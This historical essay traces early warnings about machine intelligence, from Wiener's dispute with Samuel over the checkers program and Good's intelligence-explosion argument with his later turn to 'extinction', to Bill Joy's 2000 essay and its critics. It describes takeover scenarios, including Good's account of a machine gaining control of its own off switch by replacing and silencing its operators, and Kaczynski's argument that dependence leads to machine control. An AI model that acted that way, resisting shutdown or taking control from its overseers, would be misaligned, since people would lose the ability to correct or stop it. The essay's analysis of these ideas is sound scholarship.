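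The opinion in Samuel's reassuring article was evidently his own, although it also suited his employer, IBM, which sold computers. By Schaeffer's account, IBM's president had arranged to show the checkers program to shareholders in 1956 and correctly predicted that the stock would rise by fifteen points. But in 1981, fifteen years after retiring from IBM, Samuel was still writing of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He did not overrate his own work either, and the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes him as realistic about how far machines still were from human intelligence.

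### God and Golem, Inc.

Wiener returned to the subject in the last book he prepared for publication, which appeared in 1964, the year he died. He now named Samuel and conceded that the program's victories were less impressive than he had made them sound, because Samuel was not a checkers expert and could beat the program again after a little more instruction and practice. Wiener still insisted that the machine had learned to win, and had done so fairly consistently for a considerable period.

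Wiener also answered the objection that a designer builds in everything his machine does, without attributing it to Samuel. He accepted that this was true in one sense, but said the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he would have had no trouble beating it. That inference is a little hasty, because a player can know exactly how his opponent chooses moves and still lose because he calculates more slowly. But this doesn't weaken Wiener's argument about time, since a designer who cannot calculate fast enough is no better able to intervene than one who never understood the method.

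Wiener also changed his comparison of the machine to a slave. In 1960 the slave was dangerous because he was too clever to obey. In the book, the machine is like the slave of the lamp in the *Arabian Nights*, who never talks back or questions an order. Wiener thought this appealed to people he called gadget worshipers, who prefer machines to unreliable subordinates and like to pass responsibility for terrible decisions to a device that seems objective. His warning no longer depended on the machine having a will of its own, so Samuel's argument is much harder to use against the book than against the lecture. It is unclear whether Samuel's refutation prompted the change.

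Wiener now applied "The Monkey's Paw", his example since 1949 of a wish granted too literally, to the war game. He argued that a machine playing to win will sacrifice its own side unless the definition of victory includes that side's survival. He wrote that he had nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States and Russia were toying with such machines.

Wiener also considered which jobs suit a learning machine. Such a machine needs a clear, objective test of success. Checkers has one, since nobody can doubt who has won, but most human purposes do not. Wiener gave the example of translation, where he knew of no set of rules a machine could use to judge whether a translation was good. He proposed keeping an expert translator in the system to judge its output and teach it, as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, where a machine might suggest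 what to look for but should not finish the job without the doctor. He would not want to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

This remedy restores the human correction that Wiener had feared losing. It works when the person can tell a good result from a bad one and has time to act, so it is more promising for translation than for nuclear war, in which, as Wiener pointed out, nobody has any experience. He considered automatic safeguards a poor substitute. A fail-safe device makes a machine break down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding, but engineers can design one only for a danger they have already recognized. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was "essentially intellectual laziness".

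### What the program could establish

The checkers program may have helped to change Wiener's mind, though the evidence is thin. He had already imagined a defiant machine in 1949. He was much calmer in a 1952 paper, which Samuel (1981) quotes in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, writing that the machine's dangers were "not those of an independent will" but came from human stupidity and shortcomings. By the end of 1959 he was saying that learning machines escape their makers' control. The program's success came between these two statements and is the main new evidence in the lecture. It probably made him readier to press in public a worry he already had, so the demonstration was at most part of the reason for the change. Unlike his 1945 letters, these statements do not record him changing his mind, and they cannot rule out other causes.

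Samuel knew the program better than anyone, and it did not alarm him at all.

Samuel's program refuted the belief that Wiener had attacked at the start of his lecture, at least in the form that a machine can never outdo its maker at a skill the maker has to teach it. Samuel did not know the right weights, but his program found weights good enough to beat him. One such program is enough to refute the belief, so its later losses to masters do not change this.

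Samuel's checkers program was poor evidence of how quickly machines would improve. Wiener reported that friends of his expected chess programs to reach master level within 10 to 25 years. They were about right, since a machine called Belle earned the title of master in the United States in 1983. But Belle relied on special hardware to search positions very fast, and Samuel's kind of learning had little to do with its success.

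The program also gave Wiener almost no evidence for his fears about speed and purpose. It waited for its opponent to move, so Samuel had time to study its play and win again. Its purpose, winning at checkers, was easy to state exactly. Give-away checkers came closest to the case that worried Wiener, but the mistake there would have been obvious. He had to argue the rest from fables and from imagined factories and wars. Those arguments may still be right, but they would be no stronger if Samuel had lost every game to his program.

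## I. J. Good, 1959–1998: from "survival" to "extinction"

In 1962 Good took Wiener's side on Samuel's checkers program. Scientists often said that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to, but Good thought this cliché was becoming less convincing now that programs could play checkers and prove geometry theorems. His argument about where this would lead did not depend on Samuel's program or any other machine of the time.

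Good came to the subject with wartime experience of computers. According to *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from Virginia Tech, where he ended his career, he worked with Turing in Hut 8 at Bletchley Park on the German Enigma code. The IEEE Computer Society lists him as one of seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an electronic codebreaking computer.

### The argument in steps

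Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into a few lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses people at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself.
2. Each new machine could do the same, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
3. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

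The first step is fairly safe. People's best design produced the first machine, so a much better designer should be able to improve on it. The second step also assumes that the improvements do not run out. If every redesign makes the machine 10 per cent more capable, after fifty redesigns it is about 117 times as capable. But if the first redesign adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good knew that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In 1962 he had called it "odds on" that there was none, which is much weaker than "unquestionably".

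B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, told television viewers in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money. He still thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price, though he gave no evidence for that ratio.

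Good opened the paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", but never properly explained the claim. Barrat gives the arms race, pollution and war as the reasons. Good wrote only that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve problems "created by microbes and men" as well as the social problems the machine itself caused.

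Good's attempt to put a price on the machine shows how uncertain his optimism was. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it. If the machine's value were certain to be positive, spending that much would be worthwhile even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, because 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 10⁻³.

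The uncertain sign makes a large difference to this sum. Good did not work it out, but suppose that a bad machine does as much harm as a good one does good, and let *q* be the chance that a finished machine turns out well. The expected value of having one, in Keyneses, is

*q* × 10⁶ − (1 − *q*) × 10⁶ = (2*q* − 1) × 10⁶.

At *q* = 0.6 this is a gain of 200,000 Keyneses, and at *q* = 0.4 it is an equal loss. The cost of building the machine hardly matters beside either figure. Good thought rational people should maximize expected utility, with some allowance for the effort of thinking. Someone who reasons this way can go from urging that the machine be built early to dreading it after a fairly small change in *q*.

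### Dangers and remedies, 1958–1982

Good's first long statement was a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The lecture was mostly about the Perceptron, and Good was not very impressed with it. He noted that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and that nobody had properly reported the experiments, though he had heard a rumour that the machine could tell squares from circles.

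On the last page Good described a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. There he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he wrote, was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He also wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers. He expected artificial brains to be of little use until they were near a critical size and extremely good soon afterwards, and he thought a series of partly intelligent programs would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

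The idea was probably older than the lecture. In the notes to his 1962 chapter, Good traced the idea of an "explosive" development of science both to the IBM paper and to a book review he had published in 1951, and he cited the review again in 1965. If the review already contained the idea, Good had it seven years before he assessed the Perceptron for IBM, and Barrat is wrong to suggest that the Perceptron gave it to him. Barrat also reports, from an interview Good gave in 1996, that work on neural networks moved Good to write the 1965 paper. That could still be true, since Good may have believed the idea for years before something prompted him to write it up.

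Good's 1962 chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is the most cheerful of these documents. He reckoned that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for slightly more. People could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it for a better design. Good considered the objection that a machine cannot have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. He answered that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain.

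Good foresaw unemployment, and overpopulation once the machines had eliminated disease. He also saw a danger that rival machines would come into conflict, so he eventually wanted only one of these "oracles", under the control of the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one first, he expected the two machines to hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably" to decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government. His guess for the date was 1978, and he thought the result would be well worth its price.

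Good's only apparent reason for expecting the merger was that machines could pool their thinking much faster than a human committee can. But two chess programs could exchange positions that quickly and still be opponents. He also didn't explain why either government would allow the connection. He had already identified competition between nations as a problem in 1962, and he was relying on the machines to solve it.

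Good then advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). HAL, the film's murderous computer, presumably owed much to him, according to Virginia Tech's library blog. In 1970 he published *Some future social repercussions of computers*, the paper in which he sounded most worried so far. He again expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he hoped that the safeguards would have been thoroughly discussed by 1980.

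In the same paper he attacked the idea that people could simply switch the machine off. His machine never has to fight anyone for the switch:

1. It recommends who should operate it, and advises paying them well.
2. It picks older men, who will not worry about losing their jobs.
3. It replaces these operators with robots.
4. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

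The first two steps are only advice, which people would probably take. Wiener had worried that people might not know when to use the switch, whereas Good argued that by the time they knew, they might no longer control it. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, as they should with politicians.

He then considered what would follow if the machines took over and people became extinct. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, the result would be "only a zombie world", busy and complicated but pointless. He put its utility at zero, which he preferred to the negative utility of the many past societies in which a few lived in luxury and most in misery. Good wrote this calm account of human extinction twenty-eight years before the note that made his change of mind famous.

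Good's essay on ethical machines, which lukeprog dates to 1982, addresses a difficulty in the 1958 plan. Someone has to say what serving people means before a machine can be given that aim, and Good observed that after 2,500 years philosophers were nowhere near solving problems of that kind. He did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers.

This has the same flaw as the proviso about docility in the 1965 paper. If the builders ask the machine how to make it ethical, they can trust its answer only if it already has good aims, in which case they hardly need the answer. A good answer may be easier to check than to find, as a mathematical proof often is, which would partly solve the problem. But ethics has no agreed method of checking, and Good's own remark about 2,500 years is a reason to doubt that people would recognize the right answer.

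### The note of 1998

Good did not take back the sentence about survival in any of these documents. He did so only in the note for his IEEE award, where he called the sentence "his words during the Cold War" and suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival". His reason was that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and he added that he thought people were lemmings.

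Good ended the passage with another line from the 1965 paper, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". A deus ex machina is a god lowered onto the stage by crane in ancient drama to resolve the plot. In 1962 Good had welcomed the prospect of an effective one. In 1965 he was writing about engineering and meant that the first machine would probably resemble a brain. The same words read more like a warning that the machine will have our faults when they come straight after the lemmings, although he may just have liked the phrase.

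### How reliable is the report?

These lines come from Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention* (2013), which is careless about background. Barrat puts Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, but Virginia Tech gives it as Hut 8. He places Rosenblatt at MIT, but Good's references in the IBM lecture and the 1962 chapter place Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Barrat also lists the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy among the events leading up to Good's idea of the intelligence explosion, but Good had described the explosion nearly four years before the crisis and finished the first draft of the 1965 paper seven months before Kennedy died.

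These are mistakes in summarizing other people's history, and copying out a document is easier. Part of the copy can also be checked, because Good's note quotes two sentences from his 1965 paper, and both match the original. Before Barrat saw any document, Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told him that Good had changed his view of the intelligence explosion. She then needed time to remember the occasion and find the document. Her memory and the document support each other, although both reached Barrat through her.

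An independent copy would settle the matter, and one may exist. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Good from "Excerpts from Acceptance Speech for the 1998 Computer Pioneers Award", on a website about the history of computing at Chilton, where Good was working by the time the 1965 paper appeared. Some of what he wrote for the award therefore probably reached people other than Pendleton, though Barrat thought only Pendleton was likely to know of it. The citation alone does not establish that the excerpts include the line about extinction, so Barrat remains the authority for its exact wording.

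In March 2005 Virginia Tech reissued the opening of Good's paper as a technical report with "survival" unchanged, which seems to point the other way. But reprints normally keep the original words, and the university may have produced this one without asking him. At most it shows that he, or whoever handled the reprint, saw no need to add a correction.

Good probably meant the line seriously, but without being anywhere near certain. Barrat calls the biography playful, and Good enjoyed odd ideas, such as his "quarter-baked" theory that God sends more coincidences to people who doubt Her. Swapping one word in a famous sentence is the sort of joke he liked, and he wrote only that he "suspects" the change is right. But the sentence about international competition gives a reason and contains no joke.

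### How far he turned

Barrat calls this a U-turn partly because, until he saw the note, he had grouped Good with optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Good's papers only partly support that grouping. He had written about extermination in 1959 and redundancy in 1965, and in 1970 he described a takeover step by step. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, another writer whom lukeprog quotes, put both halves of Good's view into one sentence, writing that human survival might depend on the machine or that the machine might take over.

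Good seems to have lost confidence in the remedies. From 1958 to 1982 he always suggested one, even if it was only to ask the machine. Several depended on cooperation, through the United Nations, an association to study the dangers, or a scheme in the 1970 paper for "press-button peace" based on computerized cooperation between countries. In 1998 he treated competition between countries as impossible to overcome and, at least in the lines that Barrat printed, suggested no remedy.

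The timing is odd, because by then the Cold War had been over for several years and cooperation between the great powers looked easier than in 1962. His remark about "his words during the Cold War" may partly explain this. If he had wanted the machine mainly to save people from a nuclear war, the benefit of building it early shrank when that war became less likely, while the risk from the machine stayed the same. But that would explain only why he dropped the word "survival". It would not make extinction more likely or competition harder to stop.

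The argument from competition was not new either. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes at length, had argued that a country that let a superhuman machine make its decisions would quickly dominate the others, so every major nation would have to hand over control or submit to one that had. Good could have accepted this at any time in the next thirty-two years. Why he had done so by 1998 is not on record, because nobody has published anything he wrote on the question between the 1982 essay and the note. His case therefore meets the tests for an earlier and a later view, but not the test for a record of what came between them.

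The published lines do not mention Deep Blue or any other computer, although Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in May 1997 and Good was a keen chess player who had discussed automatic chess with Turing during the war. They do not mention his failed forecasts either. In 1958 he had guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. In 1965 he had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. By 1998 the first range had passed and the second date was close. Someone judging by the performance of machines might well have relaxed by then, but Good became more worried, which suggests that reasoning changed his mind. As a statistician he had a term, "dynamic probability", for a probability that changes through thought alone.

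If so, his reason has to be judged on its merits, and "cannot prevent" is too strong as a general claim about rival states. A treaty banning chemical weapons came into force in April 1997, and most of the great powers had joined it by the time Good wrote his note. But chemical weapons had never given their owners much advantage, since other armies could protect themselves with masks and suits. An ultraintelligent machine, if its owners could control it, would outdo a rival's best scientists and strategists, and a government that believed this would find it far harder to give up.

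## Bill Joy, 1998–2000: forecasts, a technical surprise, and the replies to his essay

In 1998, the year Good suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction", Bill Joy also began to fear intelligent machines. Joy had hardly thought about them before, though Good had been writing about them for forty years. Joy had led the design of the Berkeley version of Unix, an operating system that became standard in research, and then helped to found Sun. Karin (2000) noted in a reply to him that he also co-chaired the committee that advised the American president on information technology.

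Joy's own account is nearly the only evidence of how he changed his mind. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the April cover story of *Wired*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to a day in the autumn of 1998 when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He was writing within about eighteen months of that day, so his memory of it had little time to change. Kurzweil (2000) confirmed part of the account in *Promise and Peril*, writing that he had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention".

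### From a hotel bar to molecular electronics

Joy and Kurzweil had both spoken at a technology conference, and Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness. Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on stage. He said that technological progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this could not happen because robots could not be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and had taken it for science fiction. It affected him now because he respected Kurzweil, who had a record of building what he imagined and thought this future was close. Searle's objection was little comfort even if it was right, since a machine does not have to be conscious to replace a person.

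Kurzweil's confidence came from a calculation. He believed that the pace of technical change doubled every ten years, and that the twenty-first century would therefore bring as much progress as about 20,000 years at the present pace. His figure comes out if the first decade runs at twice the pace of 2000, the second at four times, and so on:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years' worth.

In Partisan Review (2002), Kurzweil recalled a Nobel-winning biologist who had said that runaway nanotechnology was a hundred years off. Kurzweil accepted the figure as an amount of progress, but held that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade would then bring 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third the remaining 40, so the wait would be 25 years. The arithmetic is correct, but technical progress in general has no unit, so the doubling is Kurzweil's reading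 of history and not a measurement.

In the bar he gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which described a future in which people come close to immortality by merging with machines. What troubled Joy most was a long quotation in it. Its writer supposed that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. If a small elite keeps control of them, it no longer needs anyone else's work, and it may exterminate the rest of humanity, let it die out, or keep it like domestic animals. If the machines make the decisions, they need not seize power to end up with it:

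1. Machines decide better than people, so people hand over more and more decisions.
2. Society becomes so complex that people can no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently.
3. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, which leaves them in effective control.

Joy learned only when he turned the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a former mathematician. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning". He began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written the argument.

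In Good's 1970 paper, a machine schemes to control its own off switch, whereas the process Kaczynski described is harder to notice because nobody schemes. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, Toth-Fejel (2000) objected that people can choose not to depend on machines, as the Amish do. A religious community can, but a company that turns down good advice from a machine will lose business to one that takes it. Kaczynski's step from dependence to machine control is shakier. Cities already depend so heavily on electricity that a month without it would kill many people, yet engineers still decide how the grid runs. His argument also requires that people stop understanding the decisions, and the only reason he gave for this was that society would grow more complex.

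Around the same time, Joy read *Robot*, by Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people with the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals largely displaced after a land bridge joined the continents. In a completely free market, he argued, robot-run industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving up their price until people could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

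The marsupials are a doubtful example, since several of the large marsupial-like predators seem to have died out before their northern rivals arrived. The economic argument does not depend on them, but it does depend on who owns the robots, because anyone with a share in the industries that bid up the price of land also receives some of their profits. Moravec's tax would give everyone such a share, and his forecast is gloomy only if the tax fails.

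Joy then flew to Los Angeles for dinner with Danny Hillis, who had co-founded a company that built a powerful parallel supercomputer. Joy respected his technical knowledge more than anyone else's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was responding to Kurzweil's picture of people merging with robots, not Moravec's of robots outcompeting them economically, though Joy had shown him the other passages too. Hillis had told Kurzweil that he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. The same material alarmed Joy but not Hillis, partly because Hillis did not mind the outcome that Joy dreaded.

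Until the summer of 1999 Joy also had a technical reason to doubt that any of this was near. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year and a half to two years, and the power of computers roughly with it. Joy, who had designed processors, expected the trend to hit physical limits in about 2010. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical. Hasslacher may have had in mind a July 1999 result from Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles, where a team had made simple logic gates from molecular switches that could be flipped only once.

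Joy now expected Moore's law to last another thirty years and to yield machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. At a doubling every eighteen months, his old and new expectations compare like this:

| Moore's law ends in | Doublings after 2000 | Gain over a computer of 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 6.7 | about 100 times |
| 2030 | 20 | about 1,050,000 times |

The difference matters because of a common estimate of the brain's computing speed. John Koza, who invented a way of evolving programs, estimated that the brain has about 10¹² connections that each act in about a millisecond, or 10¹⁵ operations a second in total, according to notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, put the processors of the day at about 10⁹. A hundredfold gain would leave a computer 10,000 times slower than Koza's estimate for the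 brain, while a millionfold gain would match it. Most neuroscientists count at least a hundred times as many connections as Koza did, which would delay a match by ten years or more.

Joy wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine, because the ability to think was so clearly absent. Now it occurred to him that he might be building the tools for "the technology that may replace our species". His conversion was argument-driven. No program had frightened him, and the news about molecular electronics was evidence about components, which other people's forecasts connected to intelligence.

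As early as 1989, Joy told a conference on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, that scientists could not ignore the ethics of their work. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he stopped worrying. In 1999 he reread Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the book that had made him enthusiastic about nanotechnology in the 1980s, and found a long section on dangers that he had almost forgotten.

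### Three technologies and one remedy

Joy's essay covers robotics, including AI, together with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, because the products of all three fields might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many". If a tiny machine and each of its copies made a new copy every hour and never ran out of material, there would be 2²⁴ of them, or almost 17 million, within a day. Joy feared an engineered plague, and tiny machines that would consume the living world and leave what Drexler's followers called "gray goo". He also feared that robots would displace humans, since he thought it only a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

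Joy was equally worried about who would hold the technology. He wrote that nuclear weapons need rare materials and secret information, but with the new technologies "knowledge alone will enable the use of them". One angry person might do what only a state could do before. Companies were developing the technologies for profit and had no reason to publicize the dangers.

Experience up to 2000 does not support Joy's claim about knowledge. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo roof in 1993 but killed nobody, because it had used a harmless strain meant for vaccines. Its nerve gas attack on the subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. The sect knew what it wanted to make but lacked the practical skill to make it well. Joy could answer that he was writing about the next few decades, in which better tools might replace that skill.

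Joy's historical example was the atomic bomb. The physicists at Los Alamos began work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and they kept going after Germany surrendered. They tested it although an early calculation had suggested that it might set fire to the atmosphere, and a later one still put the chance at three in a million. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that a project can continue after the reason for it is gone, and that it should be stopped early. Wiener had responded to the atomic bomb by refusing military work.

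Joy rejected escape into space because people might take the danger with them. He also rejected Drexler's proposed shield, a kind of planetary immune system made of tiny machines, because it might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. That left relinquishment, which Joy defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He pointed to the United States, which had unilaterally given up biological weapons, and to the treaties that followed in 1972 and 1993. Scientists would take an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it. Inspectors would have to visit companies as well as laboratories, and Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy.

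Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale. This is a serious weakness in his proposal, because the 1972 treaty on biological weapons provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty on chemical weapons does have inspectors and would have been a better model, but they mostly look for large stocks and factories, and Joy's main point was that the new dangers would need neither.

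Joy said little about the control problem. Wiener and Good had asked how to give a machine the right aims, but Joy proposed not building it. He drew a more modest and more solid argument from his own expertise, and it did not depend on Kurzweil or molecular electronics. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, thought they were "not nearly there yet", and concluded that people overestimate their ability to design things.

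### Stanford, 1 April 2000

As the essay was reaching readers, Joy defended it at a Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who came to fear AI much later, organized the event. Kurzweil's and Moravec's 1999 books prompted it, according to the announcement in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. An audience member, writing in Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), put attendance at 700 to 800.

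Nobody on the panel denied that intelligent machines were possible eventually, but this proves little because Hofstadter admitted leaving out serious doubters, as another listener reported in Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*. The closest to a doubter was John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by imitating natural selection. Holland said that software had not kept up with Moore's law. Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, and adding a few rows to the board cancels years of gains in speed. He also said that predictions thirty years ahead always fail unless a strong theory supports them. This objection applied directly to Joy, whose theory covered chip speed but not what programs would do with it.

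Moravec used Joy's own premises to argue against his remedy. If the technologies need no special materials and work on a small scale, he argued, the chance of stopping them is "essentially zero", since any company that improves a process slightly grows at its rivals' expense. He also addressed the danger in the talk, which is transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. Anyone can learn to make dynamite, he said, and societies have developed ways to cope. If somebody released an engineered disease, there might be considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people as had made it would work on a defence.

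He then gave his own forecast. In 1979 a robot cart at Stanford had needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. With a billion instructions a second, roughly the brainpower of a guppy by his reckoning, a robot could now map its surroundings in three dimensions every second. He planned to produce, before 2010, a vacuum cleaner that would explore a house by itself and run when nobody was home. He expected general-purpose robots as clever as a lizard to follow, perhaps as soon as 2010, and a second generation that could learn like a mouse about ten years later. A third generation would rehearse its actions in a simulated world and a fourth would reason, all within thirty or forty years.

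Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnologist, said that banning research would leave people ignorant of the dangers while "bad guys" got the technology anyway. He wanted to know first whether nanotechnology favours attackers or defenders. Joy asked him which side biological weapons favour, and Merkle said he was not sure. The writer on Slashdot found this answer embarrassing, but a commenter who had been in the hall thought it fair. The commenter reported that when Joy asked the audience about nanotechnology, about half raised their hands for attack and a third for defence. The commenter also reported that over two thirds raised their hands when Merkle asked whether the question needed more study.

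Joy made the stronger case in that exchange on biology, since an attacker chooses the germ and when to release it, and defenders then need months to make a vaccine. Merkle was more convincing on nanotechnology, because the audience was voting on the effects of machines that nobody had built.

Kurzweil mocked Joy during the discussion with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on computers. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that unrestrained development of everything was probably naive.

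### How narrow a ban?

Kurzweil published his considered reply in October. He defended Joy against critics who called the dangers impossible, but disagreed with him about the remedy. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it results from a trend towards smaller parts throughout technology, and thousands of groups pursue it for different reasons. Like Joy, he drew on the Unabomber, quoting Kaczynski's argument that one cannot keep the good parts of technology and throw out the bad. He said a broad ban would deny treatments to millions of sick people and drive the work underground, where terrorists "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise".

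Kurzweil therefore proposed giving up only specific technologies. Engineers would not build machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Machines that copied themselves under controlled conditions would have to fetch their instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. He also proposed police surveillance and technical defences, and used computer viruses as a test case. Viruses also copy themselves, and people at first feared that they would destroy the networks, but the damage had stayed well below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers. He expected a far stronger effort against anything that could kill.

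Joy never listed what he would ban, and he wrote of giving up "certain" technologies, so he and Kurzweil disagreed less than their reputations suggest. Joy's best answer to Kurzweil is that the central computer would stop an accident, but someone who wanted a plague would build a version without it. The comparison with computer viruses is also weaker than it looks, because an engineer can disconnect an infected computer and restore it from a copy, which nobody can do with a dead patient. Even so, the Soviet programme supports Kurzweil's warning about secret work, and it shows that governments as well as terrorists would do it.

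Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose what to ban. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people still cannot agree whether cars have been good for society, yet Joy wanted such judgements made in advance. This objection is right for most inventions, and it is strongest for those like AI, in which the same machine does both the good and the harm. But a ban on making smallpox more contagious does not require anyone to judge biology as a whole.

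### What society does in the meantime

John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had left out everyone except the engineers. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the steps after the first were trivial. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they recalled a physicist who in 1940 had promised every household a uranium power plant, and experts who as late as 1974 expected the United States to have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century. It had about 100, because protesters, regulators, costs and accidents had limited construction. They also cited genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until consumers refused them.

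They also answered the argument from self-replication. Malthus had calculated that population, doubling every 25 years, would grow 256-fold in two centuries while food grew only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food kept pace, because families and farms both changed. Anything that copies itself depends on its environment for supplies, and Merkle had pointed out that artificial replicators work only in carefully controlled environments. A virus that kills its hosts too fast runs out of hosts. People can also change the environment through sanitation, quarantine and rules for laboratories. Toth-Fejel, who worked in the field, reported that designing gray goo had proved much harder than its inventors first thought.

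Brown and Duguid's reply is the best, and it badly weakens Joy's case about nanotechnology. He can still defend his case about germs. A plague may kill a great many people before it burns itself out, and protesters cannot boycott a secret laboratory as they can a seed company. The restraints on nuclear power worked on large, expensive plants with known owners, and the technologies Joy was writing about had none of these features. Brown and Duguid conceded that warnings such as his help society to react, but complained that he had predicted the danger and left out the reaction.

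They were far too confident about AI. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning or common sense of a five-year-old, and reported that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had settled on a rating of zero out of five for the possibility that robots would eventually displace people. The writer James Woudhuysen argued in *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* (2000) that Joy treated whatever is possible as if it would happen and ignored the cost of developing it. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Raj Reddy, who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, also objected on grounds of cost, saying that society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI, though most of it went into software.

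### Brittle software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, thought Joy and Kurzweil shared a mistake. His *One Half a Manifesto*, published by the website Edge in 2000, attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs that treats computing as a way of explaining everything. In an interview with MetroActive, he gave the practical reason he was not worried. Processors get faster, he argued, but programs do not improve to match. "Software is brittle," he said, meaning that it breaks if any small thing is wrong. He concluded that neither Joy's tiny robots nor Moravec's artificial minds would come about.

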